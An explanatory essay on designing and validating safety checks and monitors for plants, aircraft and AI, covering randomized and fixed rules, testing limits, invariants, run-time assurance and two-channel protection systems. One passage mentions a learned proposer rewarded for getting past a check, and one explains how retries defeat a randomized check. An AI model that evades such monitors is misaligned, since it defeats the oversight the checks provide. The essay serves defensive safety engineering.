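Approving actions is the opposite case, because one "allow" is enough for the action to go ahead. Repeated random draws therefore raise the risk of a missed hazard, whereas they lower it when one block is enough to keep the plant safe. The same plant can be in both situations within an hour. After a trip, an operator asks permission to restart, and if the check makes a new random draw for each request, an operator who keeps asking will eventually get a "yes".

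A safe action that the check blocks by chance can pass on the second try, but a latching trip turns every random false alarm into a shutdown. A check that runs ten times a second and trips falsely on 1 run in a million shuts the plant down about every 28 hours. To keep false trips below one a year, the rate must be under about 1 in 300 million runs. IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries, requires engineers to specify a maximum rate of false trips for each safety function.

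The persistence argument has two further limits. The first is that there may be time for only a few checks. If the pressure will reach 12 bar in three seconds and the valve takes two seconds to close, a check that runs ten times a second can run only ten times before it is too late. If each run has a 1 per cent chance of detecting the fault, the check will catch it in time in about 10 per cent of cases.

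The other limit is that repeating the check helps only if each draw has some chance of revealing the hazard. If design C's brake model has no entry for ice, none of the 100 futures will include ice, however many times the check runs.

When varying the tests helps, the variation can be deterministic. Suppose a check has 100 test scenarios, only one of which would reveal the fault, and has time to run one scenario per decision. Running them in order is certain to find the fault within 100 decisions, while picking one at random each time finds it with a probability of 63 per cent. The verdict is deterministic if the position in the list is declared as an input.

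### Why an average cannot beat its best member

Decision theory offers a more general argument, which does not depend on repetition. Suppose a given reading means a 2 per cent chance that the robot cannot stop in time, and assign a loss of 1,000 to a collision and 10 to a false trip. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 for allowing the motion and 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 for blocking it. A check that randomly allows the motion a quarter of the time has an expected loss of 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 9.8 = 12.35, more than always blocking it.

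In general, if a random rule uses fixed rule *i* with probability *wᵢ*, its expected loss is the weighted average of the fixed rules' losses *Lᵢ*:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = \sum_i w_i L_i \ge \min_i L_i$$

The mixture's expected loss is an average of the fixed rules' expected losses, and an average is never lower than its smallest value, so at least one fixed rule does as well as the mixture. Mixing matches the best fixed rule only when the rules tie. In the example, they tie when the chance of a collision is 10 in 1,010, or just under 1 per cent.

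The proof assumes that the designer knows the losses and probabilities and wants the lowest average loss. *Dice-sion Making under Uncertainty* shows that a random decision can beat every fixed one when those assumptions fail. This can happen under some risk measures that add a penalty for spread to the average loss. It can also happen when the designer does not know the probabilities and dislikes that uncertainty. For that case, the paper shows how to construct a problem in which a random decision is strictly better, under a mild technical condition. An engineer who plans for the worst possible probabilities is in much the same position as one who faces an intelligent opponent.

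### An opponent who studies the rule

Wald (1950) showed that a statistical decision problem can be treated as a two-person game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The cautious player picks a minimax rule, one whose worst case is least bad, and that rule may involve chance.

For example, a check on a control network may have time to run only one of two tests on each command, one for forged sensor data and the other for forged set points. If the check always runs the sensor test, an attacker who knows this will forge set points and succeed every time. If it chooses by a fair coin toss, either attack succeeds half the time, even if the attacker knows about the coin. The averaging argument still holds when the mix of attacks is known and doesn't depend on the check. If 70 per cent of attacks forged sensor data regardless of the check, always running the sensor test would miss only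 30 per cent of attacks, while the coin toss would miss half.

Chance can also make cheating unprofitable. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) studies people who change their features, at a cost, to pass a test. The tester publishes a list of rules in advance and then picks one at random. In some cases this is more accurate than any single fixed rule. Suppose that passing is worth 100 units and that faking the required feature costs 60. Faking is worthwhile if it guarantees a pass, but not if it raises the chance of passing by only 50 percentage points.

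Both examples assume that the attacker loses something when an attempt fails. If the attacker can retry without penalty, at least one of five tries will get past the coin-tossing check with a probability of 97 per cent, so the check also needs a lockout or a penalty. Unpredictability is useful against people who would bypass an interlock or prepare for an inspection, and against a learned proposer whose training rewards it for getting past the check, but not against physical failures such as a corroding pipe. In the network example, chance decides only which test to run, and each test can still give a deterministic verdict. The check tosses a coin because it lacks the time to run both tests, which would be better.

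### A hard limit on false trips

The averaging argument can also fail when a rule must stay within a fixed limit. Suppose that rule A catches 90 per cent of hazards and trips falsely in 2 per cent of safe situations, while rule B catches 98 per cent and trips falsely in 10 per cent. The plant's owner allows a false-trip rate of at most 4 per cent. Rule B breaks the limit and rule A leaves half of it unused. A check that uses B a quarter of the time and A otherwise gets:

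$$\text{hazards caught} = 0.75 \times 90\% + 0.25 \times 98\% = 92\%$$

$$\text{false trips} = 0.75 \times 2\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 4\%$$

The mixture catches more hazards than A, the only one of the two fixed rules that the owner permits. It catches fewer hazards than B, however, and causes more false trips than A. If the owner assigned a fixed penalty to each false trip instead of limiting their number, either A or B would again be at least as good as any mixture of the two.

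Randomizing can help more when few deterministic rules meet the limit. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which only two deterministic classifiers satisfy a fairness condition, one that approves everyone and one that approves no one. Both have an error rate of one half, while a randomized classifier that also satisfies the condition has an error rate of three-eighths.

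The amount of randomness needed is usually small. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a result that, in a standard model of step-by-step decisions with one constraint, some optimal policy chooses randomly in at most one state, and only between two actions there. Ray describes another form, in which the system randomly picks one of at most two deterministic policies at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. For the plant, this would mean randomly choosing A or B at the start of each batch. Repeating a request within the batch would then gain nothing, and engineers could record the choice as a declared input.

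Whether a controller may choose between actions at random depends on whether the limit applies to an average or to every run. A limit on false trips normally applies to an average, such as trips per year, but the rule that a vessel must stay below 12 bar applies to every run. If one action takes the pressure to 13 bar and another holds it at 8 bar, choosing between them with a coin gives an average of 10.5 bar, but half the runs still exceed 12 bar. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) prove a general version of this in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*. When a limit must hold on every possible run, every action that a random rule might choose has to be safe, and a fixed rule does just as well. When the limit need hold only on average, a random rule can do better. In one of their examples, the policy that kept within the limit on every run earned no reward, while the one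 that kept within it on average earned a reward of one half.

Engineers often give up the gain from randomizing. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, notes that the usual methods for learning under constraints produce random policies, which could make a self-driving car change lanes at random. The best deterministic policy is harder to find. The problem is NP-hard, so no known fast method solves every case, but McMahan's algorithm quickly finds policies close to the best for several common kinds of constraint. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) reports that people in fields such as medical decision-making may prefer a deterministic policy even though a random one would score higher. In some of the paper's tests, the deterministic policies did substantially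 worse.

### Why a continuous score removes the need to mix

Safety checks can usually avoid this sacrifice because their sensors measure continuous quantities. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistical testing that uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a reading is when there is a hazard than when there is none. Under the lemma, the rule that catches the most hazards for a given limit on false trips blocks the readings with the highest likelihood ratios first and works downwards until it reaches the limit.

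Blocking a reading uses up some of the false-trip allowance, because the reading sometimes occurs in safe situations, but it also catches the hazards that produce the same reading. The likelihood ratio is the number of hazards caught per unit of allowance, so the best rule blocks the readings with the highest ratios first.

When a detector has only a few possible outputs, blocking on every instance of one output may exceed the false-trip allowance. Suppose that rules A and B are two settings of a detector with three outputs, low, medium and high. Rule A blocks on high, and rule B blocks on medium or high. The medium output therefore occurs in 8 per cent of hazards and 8 per cent of safe situations. Blocking on high uses 2 points of the 4-point allowance for false trips. Blocking on every medium output would use another 8, so the best rule blocks on a random quarter of them. This catches 92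 per cent of hazards with 4 per cent false trips, the same as mixing A and B.

With a continuous score, the designer can move the cut-off until the false-trip rate is exactly 4 per cent. Suppose that scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in safe situations and on 3.34 in hazardous ones. A cut-off at 2.05 reproduces rule A and one at 1.28 reproduces rule B. A cut-off at 1.75 trips falsely 4 per cent of the time and catches about 94 per cent of hazards, 2 percentage points more than the random mixture. This deterministic rule does better because it blocks the most suspicious of the medium readings, whereas the mixture blocks medium readings at random.

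A single threshold is optimal only if a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio, as Ray states. If very low and very high readings both signal danger, the best rule has two cut-offs, which are still fixed. Ray also notes that no wrapper or combination of rules can do better with the same information, though a better sensor can.

In *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) proved that if the data are continuous and the designer considers only finitely many possible distributions and decisions, every random rule has an equivalent fixed rule. Roughly speaking, the fixed rule can use the unimportant last digits of a reading in place of a random draw. *On the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (2006) extended the result to very general sets of decisions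 and kinds of loss. The 1951 paper gave counterexamples showing that the result can fail for infinitely many possible distributions without extra conditions.

Uncertainty about the false-trip rate often matters more than the gain from mixing. An engineer who observes 20 false trips in 500 safe trials estimates the rate at 4 per cent, but the true rate could easily be between about 2 and 6 per cent. That range is as wide as the unused allowance that the random mixture was meant to exploit.

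Some checks receive discrete information, such as whether a limit switch is open or closed, or whether a language model answers "safe" or "unsafe". The switch provides only two values, but a check can read the difference between the language model's scores for the two words, which is nearly continuous, and set a cut-off on it.

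## Proving a check and combining it with others

An engineer can roughly estimate how reliable a safety check is by running it for thousands of hours and counting its failures, but this method stops working when the required failure rate is very low. Civil aviation usually requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a critical system with exactly that rate has about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They do not think the requirement is unreasonable, because an aircraft has many such systems.

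### How far testing reaches

If failures occur at a constant average rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). An engineer who has seen none can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, every rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate left is:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a rate of 1 failure in a billion hours, *T* has to be about 3 billion hours, which is 342,000 years for one machine or 342 years for a thousand machines running at the same time.

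Littlewood and Strigini reach the same scale with a different argument. In their analysis, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for some time without a failure should give even odds that it will fail within the same length of time again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer therefore has grounds for an even bet on another 1,000 failure-free hours, but very little basis for confidence about longer periods.

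Repairing faults as they appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used data on six programs that other researchers had repeatedly tested and repaired. They estimated that if each program kept improving at the same pace until it met a target of 1 failure in a billion ten-hour flights, finding just the last fault that had to be repaired would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

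Testing and repair bring diminishing returns because frequent faults appear early and rare ones remain. In the tests of a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the mean time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only with another long run without failures.

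A good record with earlier products adds little confidence in a new one. If all ten products of a development method met the target, and nobody had a prior opinion about the method, the chance that the eleventh will also meet it is only 11 in 12.

Testing is much more useful for a system that acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for the billion-to-one target. They warn that slow systems usually need more computing per input, and that somebody has to work out the right answer for each test. For protection systems, Littlewood and Rushby (*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, 2012) consider it feasible to demonstrate failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000 each time the system has to act. By the rule of three,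 that takes 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. Each kind of emergency must be as likely in testing as in operation, so choosing tests at random is useful even when the check itself is deterministic.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers miss chances to reduce risk if they give up on measuring software reliability altogether. He shows that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but doubts that it is practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, its top level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

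### One test for each input

Butler and Finelli point out that software is either right or wrong for each input. Its failures look random because the outside world supplies the inputs in an unpredictable order. If a check is deterministic, one test of an input is therefore enough to show whether the check handles that input correctly, for that version of the software and its settings.

A simple check may have few enough inputs for engineers to test every combination. Suppose the pressure transmitter sends a 12-bit number, which has 4,096 possible values, and the trip also remembers whether it has already tripped. That makes 8,192 combinations, which a test rig running 1,000 tests a second can cover in about eight seconds. A robot's check with a 12-bit gap and a 10-bit speed has 4.2 million combinations, which take 70 minutes at the same rate.

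With a stochastic check, one correct verdict shows only that the check can be right on that input. To support a claimed miss rate of 1 in a million on each of the trip's 8,192 combinations, an engineer would need about 3 million runs of each without a miss. Testing them all would take the same rig 284 days, unless the engineer could calculate the miss rate from the code.

Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical as the inputs grow. Two 32-bit inputs have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take 585 years to test at a billion tests a second. Engineers also cannot safely test a sample and infer the rest. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will normally carry 30, but Littlewood and Strigini note that software has no such continuity, so a program may fail on one combination of inputs between two that it handles correctly. Engineers therefore need a proof that covers all the inputs. For a rule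 that compares one number with 10, anyone who reads the code can supply the proof. For larger checks, engineers write the required property in a formal language and have a computer check the proof.

Littlewood and Strigini had two reservations about proofs. The first was that people and proof software make mistakes, which they expected better techniques to reduce. The second, harder problem was that a proof applies to a formal description, which may differ from the real plant. They thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that none did in 1993. Proof techniques have improved a great deal since then, as the machine-checked proof for much of the Vosti language-model engine shows, but a formal description can still differ from the plant.

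These limits affect how engineers should design a system. *Design for Validation* proposes building a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. A small separate check follows that advice, because the safety argument then does not require knowing the failure rate of a large controller.

### From one safe step to all of them

Correct verdicts on every input make the plant safe only if the rule itself is good. Engineers show that the rule is good by finding an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every allowed step preserves.

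The pressure vessel becomes dangerous at 12 bar, and the check runs ten times a second. Suppose the engineers have established that the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar per second while any feed is flowing, whatever happens to temperature or feed quality, and that the shut-off valve takes two seconds to close, after which the pressure stops rising. A state is recoverable if closing the valve immediately would keep the pressure below 12 bar under every disturbance within that bound. The pressure can rise by at most 1 bar while the valve closes, so every state below 11 bar is recoverable.

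The check may leave the valve open only if the plant will still be recoverable at the next decision. In a tenth of a second the pressure can rise by 0.05 bar, so the check may allow this only below 10.95 bar. The argument then has three steps:

1. The plant starts at 8 bar, which is recoverable.
2. If the plant is recoverable at one decision, it is recoverable at the next. When the check allows the feed to continue, this follows from the rule. When the check blocks, the valve starts to close, and by the definition of recoverable the pressure stays below 12 bar all the way.
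3. Step 2 applies to the first decision, then to the second, and so on for as long as the plant runs.

The same reasoning works for any system with a backup action. Write *x* for the current state, *u* for the proposed action, *w* for a disturbance from the set *W* of disturbances within the bound, and *f* for the rule that gives the next state. If *R* is the set of recoverable states, the check follows this rule:

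$$\text{allow } u \text{ only if } f(x,u,w) \in R \text{ for every } w \in W$$

The existing set point of 10 bar is stricter than the proof requires, which leaves room for errors in the pressure reading. With exact readings, it would still work if the pressure rose at up to 0.95 bar per second. If a reaction raised the pressure faster than that, the proof would no longer apply.

The argument involves no probability, so it does not weaken as the number of steps grows. A probabilistic guarantee for each step separately does weaken. If a check has a 1 in a million chance of letting the plant leave the recoverable states at each step, the risk over an hour of 36,000 steps is bounded only at 3.6 per cent, and over a day at 86 per cent. The true risk may be far lower, for instance if all the dangerous steps fall in one rare hour, but the per-step figure alone is not enough to show that. Butler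 and Finelli calculate that a flight system with ten inputs a second needs a failure rate below about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input to meet a limit of 1 in a billion for a ten-hour flight.

With the invariant argument, the uncertainty is about whether the bound holds. If the pressure might rise faster than 0.5 bar per second once in 10,000 hours, the risk per hour is at most about 1 in 10,000, however often the check runs.

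### Guarding a controller that nobody has proved

The vessel has one simple backup action, but a spacecraft or an aircraft needs a backup controller. Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, built a check for a spacecraft that must keep one of its axes within a fixed angle of a chosen direction. They first proved that the backup controller would keep the spacecraft inside a set of safe states forever, despite any disturbing torque within a stated range. That set alone would have been too small for useful work.

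To widen it, the check calculates, before each action, every state that the craft could reach if it carried out the proposed command for a short time and then handed over to the backup controller. If all the predicted states respect the angle limit and the final ones lie inside the small proven set, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts immediately. The check encloses the possible states in boxes, which are quick to compute but larger than necessary. This can cause false trips, but the boxes never leave out a reachable state. "Nondeterministic" in the title means that the disturbance may take any value in its range, with no probabilities assigned. The verdict is still a fixed function of the inputs.

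In an experiment on a test platform at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person used a joystick to give potentially unsafe commands, and the check overrode them when necessary. The check took about a millisecond for each decision, while the platform updated its commands about ten times a second.

Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. A common version has an older name, the simplex architecture, which dates from 1998. It lets a simple controller protect a complicated one. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) standardizes run-time assurance, mainly for drones. A complex function, which may be a learned model, flies the aircraft. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor checks for unsafe behaviour, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function when the monitor triggers it. ASTM presents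 this as an alternative to proving the complex function itself. The benefits it lists include handling functions with nondeterministic behaviour and letting manufacturers upgrade them after certification with few changes to the approval.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning of the group that revised the standard. The monitor, switch and other protective parts need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed, so the strictest work remains but applies to smaller components. Every condition in which the complex function may operate also requires a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid operation under those conditions. The threshold that triggers the switch must leave the recovery function enough room to work, and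 the designers must prevent control from switching back and forth between the two functions.

The recovery functions in the standard's examples vary widely. In a German Aerospace Center project for cargo drones, the system ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it cannot fly over a town. An autopilot that learns in flight is backed up first by a conventional recovery function and then by the pilot, who can disconnect the autopilot and take the controls.

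### Contracts between components

The proof for the vessel used facts about the transmitter, the logic unit and the valve, which different companies may have built. Engineers connect such facts through contracts. A contract states what a component guarantees, provided that its surroundings meet certain assumptions. For the trip, the contracts might be:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
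| Transmitter | Temperature between −20 and 60 °C | A reading every 0.1 s, within 0.1 bar and at most 0.1 s old |
| Logic unit | Readings that meet the transmitter's guarantee | Current off within 0.05 s of a reading of 10 bar or more |
| Valve | Loss of current | Fully closed within 2 s |

Each assumption must follow from another component's guarantee or from a fact about the site. The engineers can then calculate the worst case without looking inside any component. At the last reading below 10 bar, the true pressure was at most 10.1 bar. The pressure can then rise for up to 2.25 s: 0.1 s until the next reading, 0.1 s for the age of that reading, 0.05 s for the logic and 2 s for the valve. At 0.5 bar per second, it rises by at most 1.13 bar and peaks at about 11.2 bar. A replacement valve that takes three seconds would still keep the peak below 12 bar, but one that takes four seconds would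 not.

Contracts help only if they are the right ones. Littlewood and Rushby describe a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one that the system rated healthier was in charge. It issued correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the data bus to the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both pump computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

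The warning computer followed a rule that was wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend that monitors check conditions taken from the safety argument for the whole aircraft, such as how fuel is distributed among the tanks, instead of the detailed requirements of individual components. A check on fuel distribution would also have triggered a warning much earlier in the flight.

### When risks add and when they multiply

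Real components meet their guarantees only most of the time, so a contract can include a probability. Suppose that, each time the trip has to act, the transmitter breaks its guarantee with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the logic unit with 1 in 100,000 and the valve with 1 in 1,000. The trip works if all three keep their guarantees. The chance that at least one does not is at most the sum of the three:

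$$0.0001 + 0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00111$$

The sum is an upper limit on the risk whether the failures are independent, always occur together or never occur together. If two failures can coincide, the sum counts that case twice and overstates the risk. The valve accounts for nine-tenths of the total, so a better logic unit would hardly make the trip more reliable.

When two checks guard against the same hazard and harm occurs only if both miss it, their miss rates can be multiplied, provided the misses are independent. Two independent checks that each miss 1 hazard in 1,000 will both miss about 1 in a million, but if they fail on the same hazards, they will both miss 1 in 1,000.

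Butler and Finelli show how much the chance of a joint failure depends on independence. Three versions of a program vote on each result, and each version fails once in a million runs. If they run once a second and fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

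Programs written by separate teams do not necessarily fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose that 1 input in 100 is hard, that each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Even if two versions fail independently of each other on the hard inputs, they fail together on 1 input in 10,000, a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 you would get by multiplying their overall failure rates.

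Testing cannot settle whether versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who concluded from this that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate several hundredfold.

### A check that may be perfect

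Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is legitimate. Their result came from Littlewood's work in the early 1990s on the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of the system's two channels can shut the reactor down. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it had no faults, and its required failure probability was 1 in 1,000 per demand. The other is hard-wired and so much simpler that engineers might reasonably argue its design has no faults.

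Call the complicated channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby describe B as "possibly perfect". Perfect means that B will never fail to act when safety requires it, however long it operates. Nobody can be certain of that, so B has some probability *p_B* of being imperfect. The shutdown fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, they assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives:

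$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

If A fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 10 million.

The multiplication works because B either contains a fault or doesn't, and this does not change from one demand to the next. Two fallible channels tend to fail on the same hard inputs, so A's failure makes B's failure more likely. But if the two probabilities are known, whether A fails on a given demand gives no information about whether B contains a fault. For a single design, Littlewood and Rushby suggest interpreting *p_B* as the share of versions that would contain a fault, among all those that similar teams would produce with the same methods.

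A stochastic check cannot be perfect in this sense, because it has some chance of missing a hazard on every attempt. Its designers could still multiply its miss probability by A's failure probability if they proved that its chance of a miss was at most 1 in 1,000 on every hazardous input and that its random draws were independent of whatever makes A fail. An average of 1 in 1,000 would not be enough, because the misses might be concentrated on the inputs on which A fails. The designers would also have to account for repeated draws on the same hazard, which raise the risk of a wrong "allow".

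The result for two channels also requires that they share almost no equipment, and that B's perfection be judged against what safety requires, which may differ from B's written specification. The formula leaves out random hardware failures, which engineers have to add separately. It also treats *p_A* and *p_B* as known, although in practice they are an assessor's estimates.

### Doubts that come together

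Even if A and B fail independently, the assessor's doubts about them may not be independent. If A fails in a test, the assessor may start to wonder whether the designers misunderstood the reactor, in which case B may be wrong too.

For example, suppose an assessor thinks the project is equally likely to have been good, with *p_A* at 1 in 100,000 and *p_B* at 1 in 10,000, or poor, with both probabilities a hundred times higher. Multiplying the average *p_A* by the average *p_B* gives 2.6 in a million. The correct figure is the average of the products in the two cases, 5 in a million, which is higher because both probabilities are high in the same projects.

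Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability *C* that some common problem, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared part, makes both channels fail. Their cautious estimate is then close to *C* + *p_A* × *p_B*. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, following the recommendation in British nuclear practice never to claim less than that for common causes. With *p_A* at 1 in 1,000 and *p_B* at 1 in 100, the estimate is about 2 in 100,000. Applying the same *C* to the earlier example raises the result from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 100,000. Almost all of that comes from *C*, so improving either channel would barely change the total.

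A later result by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo does not require a value for *C*. Their rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that *p_A* is below 1 in 10,000 and 90 per cent confident that *p_B* is below 1 in 10,000, the doubts are 5 and 10 per cent. The assessor can then be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million, however the two doubts are related. Within the remaining 15 per cent of doubt, the failure probability could be much higher.

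No number of successful tests can distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails extremely rarely, a further difficulty that Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) tackled in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. In their earlier work, under the least favourable assumptions about an assessor's beliefs, confidence in perfection did not rise even after infinitely many successful tests.

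They therefore replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure probability below some tiny value ε. A reactor that needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years makes 100 demands on it. If ε is 1 in 10,000, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of these demands will fail, so for practical purposes the channel is as good as perfect. If *p_B* now stands for the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the limit becomes:

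$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon\,(1-p_B) + p_A\,p_B$$

Successful tests can slowly raise confidence in quasi-perfection. In one illustrative calculation, an assessor is initially confident that B has at least a 90 per cent chance of being perfect. The upper limit on the chance that B is not quasi-perfect then falls from 10 per cent to 4.7 per cent after 1,000 successful demands and to 2.5 per cent after 100,000.

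Zhao and colleagues also show how much a small unexplained doubt can raise the limit on a system's average failure probability. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure that *p_A* is below 1 in 100,000 and 95 per cent sure that *p_B* is below 1 in 100, with ε at 1 in 10 million. The assessor can be 90 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than 2 demands in 10 million. But the limit on its average failure probability is 5 per cent, because both 5 per cent doubts might refer to the same situation, in which both channels always fail. If the assessor is also certain that *p_A* is no worse than 1 in 1,000 and *p_B* no worse than 1 in 10, the limit falls to about 5 in a million. Ruling out the worst cases can therefore lower the limit more than refining the best estimate.

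### The price in false trips

Adding a second channel, B, to channel A reduces missed hazards but increases false trips, since either channel can now shut the plant down alone. Littlewood and Rushby show that B causes false trips at a rate no higher than the probability that B is imperfect with respect to false trips, multiplied by its false-trip rate if it is. Designers have to add this rate to A's own false-trip rate and weigh the total against the hazards B will catch.

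The same calculation applies to a monitor that watches a controller in continuous use, as in run-time assurance. If the controller does something unsafe once in 100,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, hazards get past both at most once in 100 million hours, apart from those caused by the sensors they share. So a modest claim about the monitor is enough to reduce missed hazards considerably. False trips are harder to control because the controller cannot compensate for them. Where a false trip has serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby think the monitor's chance of being imperfect in this respect may have to be as low as 1 in a million. If the monitor is tested on its own and produces no false trips, a chance of around 1 in 1,000 can be enough.

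A false trip can itself be dangerous. In May 1997 an Airbus A300 operating as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled repeatedly. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, so a proof of its software would not have prevented the reset. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution, and that a more fault-tolerant data bus or better cross-checking of the sensors would have been preferable.

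### Taking the method to AI

Rushby and another safety engineer, Robin Bloomfield, later asked how much of this tradition could help with AI. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the system's surroundings, state what it must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements and confirm that these deal with every hazard. They then specify how the system will work, verify that the finished product meets the specification, and assemble an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe.

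The aviation industry is good at verification. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft that resulted from a verification failure, although the industry relies mainly on code reviews, automated code analysis and tests, and uses very little formal proof. They trace modern failures to requirements that did not deal with all the hazards. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor that measures the angle of the airflow.

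Learned models also make verification hard, because engineers do not understand in detail how the models reach their outputs. The first five steps are also difficult for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many products, because the developer does not know where customers will use the model. Bloomfield and Rushby say that random testing and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, give very low confidence. They compare the common remedy, adjusting the model itself, to the fox guarding the henhouse.

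They recommend placing a strongly assured guard around the model wherever checking a result is easier than producing it. The guard needs only limited information about the system. Reactor protection systems, for example, rely on a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity. A second, independently developed model would probably make the system safer, but it would add less to anyone's confidence, because nobody can assume that the two models will fail on different inputs.

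This approach suits a learned controller in a chemical plant because engineers already know the plant's hazards and can measure the relevant quantities. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, whose harmful answers do not correspond to a short list of measurable limits.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider "guaranteed safe" AI a partial exception to the neglect of guards. This research programme combines a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier, which they count as three of the eight steps. The steps it does not explicitly cover include the search for hazards, the validation of requirements and the overall assurance case, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone.

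Assurance 2.0 is a proposed stricter method for writing the assurance case, in which each step of the argument should follow logically from the ones below it. The people writing the case also record every doubt they can think of, then either answer it or openly accept the remaining risk. For the pressure vessel, one doubt would be whether a new catalyst could make the pressure rise faster than 0.5 bar per second.

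## Using probability to set the margin

Engineers usually use probability to choose the threshold for a fixed check. They estimate how large the measurement errors can be, decide how rarely an error may exceed the margin, and calculate the margin from those two figures. They finish this statistical work before the plant starts, and during operation the check only compares each reading with the threshold.

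### The arithmetic for the robot

The mobile robot needs 1.4 m to stop. Suppose that its scanner's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation σ of 0.05 m. The dangerous error is a reading that is too long. When the true gap is exactly 1.4 m, the check wrongly allows motion if the error exceeds the margin *m*. To keep the chance of that at *p*, the engineer sets

$$m = z_p\,\sigma$$

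where *z_p* is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve error exceeds with probability *p*. For one in 1,000, *z_p* is 3.09 and the margin is about 0.155 m. For one in a million, it is 4.75 and the margin is about 0.24 m. A thousandfold reduction in risk costs only 8 cm, because the tail of a bell curve shrinks very fast.

The chance of error applies to a single reading. At ten readings a second, a check on a robot waiting at 1.4 m would wrongly allow motion about 36 times an hour with the smaller margin and about once in 28 hours with the larger one.

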